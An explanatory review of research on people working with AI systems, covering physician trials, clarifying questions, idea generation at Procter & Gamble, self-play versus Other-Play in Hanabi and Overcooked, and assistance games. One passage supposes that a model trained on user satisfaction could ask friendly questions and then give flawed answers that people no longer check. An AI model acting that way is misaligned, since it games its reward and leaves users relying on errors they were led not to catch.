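The same type of assistance can work better on other questions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In ChatBench, where people also had the full question in front of them, users of GPT-4o scored only about three points below the model alone.

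### Judging the AI's reasons

A language model can give reasons and cite sources, and its user can judge whether they are sound. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from a system built on Llama 4 and passages it had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer. They couldn't question the system, so the study tested only one step of a conversation.

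The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The system alone was right about 87% of the time, based on the figures for the 192 questions that three physicians each rated. The result therefore looks like augmentation without synergy, although the 82.6% and 87% cover different sets of questions.

Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on the sources:

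| Physician's first answer | System's answer | What the physician did | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, but the difference is large. The sources helped physicians in general, since the system was right more often when a source seemed to support it. The danger is a wrong answer with a passage that appears to support it. Part of the pattern may arise because physicians were persuaded by the answer first and then judged its sources more favorably, as they probably would.

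### How language models establish common ground

People maintain common ground in conversation by asking what the other person meant, correcting mistakes and confirming what they have heard. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues looked for these moves in two large collections of conversations with language models and in a third where a person played the assistant. They used a language model to label each turn, after comparing its labels with their own on a sample.

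| Share of that party's turns | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User rephrases or corrects a request | About 23% | About 7% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that models clarified a third as often as their users did. That low rate alone doesn't show a fault, because people playing the assistant clarified no more often than the models. It is more telling that users had to rephrase or correct themselves three times as often with models as with human assistants. The human assistants were helping crowdworkers with set tasks, which probably left less to clarify than an open request to a chatbot. Instead of asking for clarification, the models tended to cover several possibilities in one long reply, as ChatGPT did with the vomiting patient.

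Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one collection, 12% of conversations started with a user message that signalled a misunderstanding, and after one such message, the next user message had a 30% chance of signalling one too. An early wrong assumption could cause this, or some requests may be hard to satisfy.

To test whether models ask questions when they should, the researchers collected 1,740 opening requests, some clear and some that had led to misunderstandings or further questions. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, responded appropriately to 96% of the clear requests but to only 2% of the others, and the best model scored 27% overall. A small Llama model's overall score rose to 54% when a small program predicted which requests needed a question and added a prompt telling the model to ask one.

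More recent reviews of the research describe the same habits. According to *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models rarely start a correction and usually leave it to the person. When they ask for clarification, they often do so at different points than people would. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports that models often answer an ambiguous question by choosing one interpretation, and that assumptions made early in a conversation lead to errors later.

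Each question takes the user's time, so asking more isn't always better. *When to Ask, When to Answer* treats a question as useful if the answer will narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a customer asks an assistant for "the dark jacket" and four jackets fit. If two of them have hoods, asking about the hood raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in two. Asking whether the jacket is a gift rules out none of them. In medicine, a question can be valuable even if the answer rarely changes anything. Few people who vomit have skipped an insulin injection, but the answer matters so much for those who have that it is worth asking everyone who vomits.

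### Questions make people check less

Clarifying questions have a drawback besides taking up the user's time. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each task came with three firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and gave the others a plan straight away. The plans consisted of paragraphs that language models had generated in advance and the researchers had checked. Two of the three plans that each person saw broke one of the requirements, for example by allowing two weeks for an installation that had to happen within one.

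| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more plans, both correct and flawed. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and flawed plans was 24 percentage points, against 22 in the other group, so the questions made them more willing to accept plans but left them able to tell correct plans from flawed ones about as well. They were also more satisfied and felt better understood. They accepted 60% of flawed plans when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They seem to have taken a question about installation, for example, as a sign that the assistant had dealt with installation.

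The experiment leaves out the main benefit of questions, that they can prevent errors. The researchers fixed the number of flawed plans, so questions could only affect how people responded to them. If the acceptance rates in the table held in general, questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of all flawed answers for users to accept fewer of them overall. A question that brings out a forgotten fact could easily do that, but one that only collects preferences might not. An assistant could also repeat the user's requirements beside its plan and show how it meets each one, which would make a two-week installation easier to spot.

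### An AI in place of a colleague

The tasks discussed so far have had right answers. When people develop something new, they can take what is useful from an AI's reply and discard the rest, and results look better than on those tasks. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average gain from people and AI working together was also higher for creation tasks than for decision tasks.

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day developing ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial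 side. Expert evaluators scored the results without knowing who had produced them.

| | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with the AI did about as well as two people without it. The AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without AI, research and development staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared.

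Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI barely changed average quality. Pairs with AI produced the most top solutions, but only their advantage over people working alone without AI was statistically clear. Their advantage over a single person with AI could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

Participants with AI were also worse at judging their own ideas. Everyone wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The AI's ideas were good enough to more than make up for this. The researchers suggest that people may engage less critically with a partner that tends to agree with them, or may understand ideas less well when they didn't work them out themselves.

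The experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show synergy. A comparison with the AI alone is important because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. Solutions by individuals with AI were also more than twice as long as those by individuals without it, and evaluators may have preferred the extra detail.

### Are the ideas more original?

The evidence on originality is more mixed. According to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*, Min Tang's team tested 202 university students in Germany, each of whom worked with another student, ChatGPT or Google. They had to think of unusual uses for things like a fork and imagine a world without food.

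PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports that human judges favoured the human pairs, while an automated scorer based on a language model favoured the people working with ChatGPT. A language model may give higher scores to the kind of idea that language models produce. I would trust the human judges more if the ideas are for people, but the disagreement is a reason to use both.

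A company collecting many ideas needs variety, even when each idea is good. *Study* (Axios, 2025) reports that groups using ChatGPT tended to arrive at similar concepts. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which short stories written with AI resembled each other more than stories by people did. A magazine that receives a hundred stories written with chatbots therefore gets less choice, even though the chatbot may have improved each one.

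AI may also generate better ideas without a human partner. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* compares 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas were more creative by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large difference. They were more novel and about equally useful. Studies that compare human pairs only with a person using ChatGPT would miss this difference.

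### Thought partners

In *Building machines that learn and think with people* (2024), Katherine Collins and colleagues propose a more ambitious goal for conversational AI, which is to build "thought partners" that plan, learn, deliberate and create together with a person. This requires that the system understand the person, the person understand the system, and both understand the world well enough to work on it together. They suggest drawing on cognitive science to build systems that keep explicit models of the person and the situation and revise them as they learn more.

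A system like that would represent both what might be wrong with the vomiting patient and what he might not think worth mentioning. It could then ask about regular medicines, because people who blame their food rarely mention what they take. The 2026 models in Hua's tests had the medical knowledge but seldom inferred what the patient had left out.

Zheng's experiment shows why users' impressions are a poor test of a conversational partner. People felt better understood after answering questions, even though two out of three plans broke a requirement they had in front of them. A stricter test would be to hide a decisive fact, as Hua and colleagues did with their simulated patient, and count how often the system finds it.

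Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, trace part of the problem to training. Developers commonly improve a model by having people compare its replies, and then training it to produce the kind they prefer. In simplified form, training tries to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

where *x* is the user's message, *y* is the reply, and *r* is how highly people rate it. A clarifying question may rate badly here because it doesn't yet solve anything. Chen and colleagues would instead maximise the sum over a whole exchange:

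E[Σ *r*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ; everything before step *t*)]

At each step *t*, *x*ₜ is the situation, *h*ₜ is what the person does and *a*ₜ is what the AI does. A question that scores poorly at step 1 can now be worth asking because it leads to a better answer at step 3. In programming, the reward would depend on whether the developer accepted each suggestion, whether the finished code is correct and easy to maintain, and whether she still oversees it properly.

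Chen and colleagues offer this as a research agenda, and much depends on what *r* measures. If *r* measured users' satisfaction with the whole conversation, Zheng's results suggest the AI could score highly by asking friendly questions and then giving flawed answers that people no longer check. Training on whole exchanges also requires someone to play the human side, because what the AI faces next depends on how a person responds to its last move.

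## Can an AI be trained to cooperate with people it has never met?

An AI can learn to cooperate by practising with a partner, but it may need millions of rounds, far more than people can supply. Developers therefore often have it practise with copies of itself. Since about 2019, researchers have tested, mostly in simple games, whether an AI trained this way can work with a person it has never met.

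The problem belongs to a field that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call cooperative AI. They define it as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They name four capabilities that cooperation needs, and one of their examples is a self-driving car in traffic:

| Capability | In traffic | On a shared cognitive task |
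|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Seeing that a driver urgently needs to cross several lanes | Working out what a partner knows and wants |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind about debris | Passing on facts, goals and doubts |
| Commitment | Promising to move on if another car makes room | Giving notice before dropping a requirement |
| Institutions | Congestion pricing | A clinic's rules about who decides |

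Understanding and communication matter most for a shared cognitive task. Commitment and institutions become more important when the partners' interests conflict, as they may when a worker's software agent also reports to her manager. Most of the games below give both partners the same score, so neither gains by failing to cooperate.

### Why practising with a copy fails

In self-play, an AI plays every role in a game and improves at all of them. This has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works less well for cooperation. An AI trained this way expects the other player to play as well as it does. In the paper's competitive example, the AI plans for a score of 3, the opponent makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative example, the AI counts on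 its partner to help it reach 8, the partner makes a mistake, and they get 1, the worst possible result.

Even two perfect players can fail to coordinate if there are several equally good ways to play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn its reward, and otherwise they earn nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

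In a game with ten levers, two players score only if they pull the same one, earning 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An AI trained by self-play, meaning with a copy of itself, learns to pull one of the nine better levers because the two copies can then earn 1.0 every time. Which of the nine they settle on is a matter of chance, so when this AI meets one that trained separately, they pull the same lever one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both had learned to pull the tenth lever, but self-play never leads to it because it earns less in training.

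Hu and colleagues therefore changed what the AI tries to maximise:

self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and J is their average score. φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and E averages over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine better levers but leaves the odd one where it is, because no other lever pays 0.9.

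Suppose both players pull the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise pull lever 3, one of the better levers. Self-play gives this strategy a score of 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is highest at *p* = 0. Other-Play gives it 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9, because a partner whose levers have been shuffled pulls lever 3 only one time in nine. That score is highest at *p* = 1, where both players always pull the odd lever. In practice, the programmers give each copy its own shuffled version of the game in every round, so the copies can't learn to coordinate on lever 3.

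Hu and colleagues prove that if developers have nothing in common except the rules of the game, none of them can do better by abandoning Other-Play while the others use it. But people share many other cues that Other-Play doesn't use. For example, two people facing a row of levers might both pull the leftmost one, much as two friends who lost each other in New York might both go to the same landmark.

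### Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues then tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives one of a limited number of hints, discards a card, or plays a card onto one of five coloured piles in number order. A perfect score is 25, and three misplayed cards end the game.

The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers also tried an extra training task in which the AI predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired every agent with itself and with the others:

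| Training | Score with itself | Score with the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents trained by self-play alone had developed private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, and another took the same hint to mean it should play its second card.

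Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost by misplaying three cards in 45% and 85% of those games, respectively. Other-Play helped, but people still scored about six points less with that agent than the separately trained AIs did with one another.

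### Learning from people, or from a crowd of partners

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained a small network to copy what people did. They then trained an AI agent to play well with this rough imitation of a person.

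Sixty online workers each played with one of three agents. In three kitchens, the agent that had practised with the imitation person scored higher than the two that had practised only with AIs. In the other two kitchens, it scored about as well as the better of them. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper pot and stood waiting for soup while its partner filled the lower one. In another, agents that had practised only with AIs kept bumping into people until they gave way. The advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated person, perhaps because real people learned to work around a partner that didn't adapt to them.

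In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a cooperative agent without recordings of people. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three snapshots of each, from before training, halfway through and the end. The new agent then practised with all 96 snapshots, so it met partners with different habits and levels of skill.

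Paired with a network that imitated people, the new agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, more than double the 4.7 delivered by a version that had practised only with fully trained partners and not with unskilled ones. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a group that learned together, or with a network that imitated people. People also preferred it to each of these, though the preference over the last was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047).

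### The partner people disliked

A good score did not guarantee that people would want to play with an agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows human-written rules. Nobody knew which partner was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they trusted more and which understood them better. Opinion was divided on the eighth question, about which partner demanded more mental effort.

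Some people preferred SmartBot even though they did much better with the learned Other-Play agent. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose moves they don't understand. Experts are often the first professionals to use a new system, so their dislike of it could determine whether anyone else gets to try it.

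These experiments are dated in one sense, because the agents were small networks that had learned a single game and could not explain a move or answer a question. But the conflict between scores and preferences has persisted. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people, found that a team's score only weakly predicts which AI partner people like.

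An agent's score and people's trust in it can improve together. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an *Overcooked* agent that infers what kind of strategy its partner is using and adapts to it. In an experiment with 119 people, it scored higher than two earlier kinds of agent, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those two. This fits earlier complaints from Strouse's participants about partners that did not adapt to them.

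### Language models as strangers

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they should already know many human conventions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough. Two partners saw the same ten abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One described a figure and the other had to pick it out. After every round, they saw whether they had succeeded and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times.

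| Pair | Right in the first 10 rounds | Right in the last 10 | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

People soon settled on short names such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 mostly described the shapes and their positions, and often did not adopt the names its human partners proposed. This style worked almost perfectly when two copies of GPT-5 played together. A developer who tested the model only with itself would have wrongly concluded that it was excellent at establishing common ground, as developers can when they rely on self-play scores.

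In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its descriptions short. Its descriptions became as short as people's and its partners no longer reliably recognised it as an AI, but these pairs still got significantly fewer figures right than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting the figures. The experiment used GPT-5 from October 2025 on a low reasoning setting, so a current model might do better.

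Some evidence suggests that more capable models don't reliably solve the problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language models on a signalling game. Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They earn 10 for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they have never agreed what the light means, Bob is right half the time and they earn nothing on average, whereas removing the wall guarantees them 5.

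In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light naturally means "cat", while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally means "dog". Two small models usually took the safe option, but several much larger ones did not. More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%, although copies did not interpret the light consistently.

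Hayler and colleagues also revived the lever game, with one lever that paid slightly more than the rest and another marked with a big red arrow. Some models wrote programs that chose the arrow, and others wrote programs that chose the higher payment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Labels help partners coordinate only if both give them the same importance.

To fix this, the researchers gave every agent a short set of written principles, such as avoiding any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. Pairs that had the principles consistently removed the wall. GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of nine games, and Grok 4.1 Fast in six. The principles also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a code as they played. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether agents that follow the principles are easier for a person to work with.

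Language models can judge when to involve a person if the task makes it clear who is better placed. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put an agent and a person in a maze where either could reach the target but only one could move each turn. The agent saw the whole maze and decided who moved. When the person's route was shorter, three strong models involved the person on 77.5% to 82.5% of first moves. When the routes were equal or the agent's was shorter, they nearly always made the move themselves. A weaker model, Command R, did not show this pattern.

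Here, an agent that can see both partners' positions does the routing, which shows that involving people less can be sensible. But all four human players had co-written the paper, and comparing two routes on a map is much easier than judging whether a radiologist knows something the software doesn't. No model let the person choose a direction on the first move without recommending one.

### When the AI doesn't know the goal

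Every game so far has a fixed score that both partners know, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from *Overcooked* in which a player prefers to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. It had practised with partners of many skill levels, but all of them had learned to pursue the same score.

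An assistance game is a model in which the AI has to discover the goal. A person and an AI act in the same environment, and both aim to maximise

E[Σ R(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ)]

As in Chen's formula for a whole exchange, *h*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the person's and the AI's actions at step *t*, and *s*ₜ is the situation. R is the reward, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The AI starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises it whenever the person acts:

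new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × chance of that action if θ is the goal

In an invented example, an AI thinks a cook is equally likely to want tomato soup or onion soup. A cook who wants tomato soup picks up a tomato first 90% of the time, and one who wants onion soup does so 20% of the time, perhaps to clear the counter. If she picks up a tomato, the probability that she wants tomato soup rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. A second tomato would raise it to 95%.

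Suppose adding a tomato to the pot gains 1 point if the AI's human partner wants tomato soup and loses 3 if she doesn't. If there is a 50% chance that she wants tomato soup, adding the tomato would lose 1 point on average, so the AI should wait or do something useful for either soup, such as fetching a plate. At 82%, adding it would gain about 0.3 points on average, so the AI should do so. The AI also has a reason to accept correction, because if she takes the tomato out, it learns something about what she wants.

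The same action can mean different things, depending on how the person chooses her actions. If a cook always starts with tomatoes out of habit, the AI can't learn her goal from her first move, and an AI that assumes otherwise will become confident for no good reason. A cook who knows that the AI is watching can also choose a first move that makes her goal obvious. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses this dependence in its formal account, which uses a block-building task where the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants.

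It is easy to infer a person's goal when there are only two possible soups, but most real tasks have far more possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies this problem in the block-building video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant can still infer a good deal about the plan because houses have a regular structure, so a few blocks of a wall suggest where the rest will go. With a simulated person, the new training method produced better assistants than a carefully tuned standard method, including on houses that were not in the training set.

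The model assumes that there is one goal, that the person knows it, and that both partners start with the same probabilities for the possible goals. Lindley's scientists don't fit these assumptions, because they gave an agent three different answers to one question. An assistant that treated the first answer as the goal would have been learning from one member of a team that hadn't yet agreed.

### From games to professional work

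In some ways, cooperating is easier at work than in these games. Partners who can't agree on anything beforehand are rare outside experiments, because colleagues share training and procedures and can ask each other what they mean. Siu and colleagues point out that even Hanabi players normally agree on conventions before they start. A written procedure could help an AI work with people it has never met, as it helps a new co-pilot, and Hayler's principles are a simple version of one.

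Training an AI for a workplace is also harder in other ways. A hospital can't score every action or repeat a case a million times, and its staff have more habits than cooks in a small kitchen. Strouse and colleagues found that adding training partners stopped helping much after 32, but warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistic number. Language models could be used to simulate people, but *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) found it difficult to make them give instructions as people do. People described a page layout a little at a time, while most of the models described all of it at once. Pairs of AIs also matched the target layout better than people working with an AI, so tests with simulated users would have overstated how well people did.

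Studies closer to professional work suggest that being a good partner takes more than doing the task well. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared language models with groups of people in earlier studies. When teammates had to pool information to find out who caused a car crash, every leading model chose the right driver, as did 93% of the human groups. The models did worse than good human teammates mainly when they had to deal with a problem that a teammate had caused. The conditions were not fully matched, but the finding is plausible because an agent that has practised only with cooperative partners has had no reason to learn how to handle such problems.

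*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 data analysis sessions with simulated people and AI agents. Adding a collaborator could make a team do worse when nothing organised the work. A shared memory and a rule that a particular member had to approve certain actions together improved results, most clearly in teams of three. Both are institutions in Dafoe's sense, and an organisation can introduce them without retraining the AI.

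In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), 40 pairs of people searched for information and wrote reports together. Language-model assistants made the work feel less demanding and improved the pairs' sense of teamwork, but the reports were not necessarily better. Hanabi players, by contrast, had disliked an AI partner even though they scored just as well with it. An organisation choosing an AI partner therefore needs to measure both how well people perform with it and how much they like it. It needs to do this with staff who had no part in developing the AI, because good results with other AIs don't show how well it will work with them.
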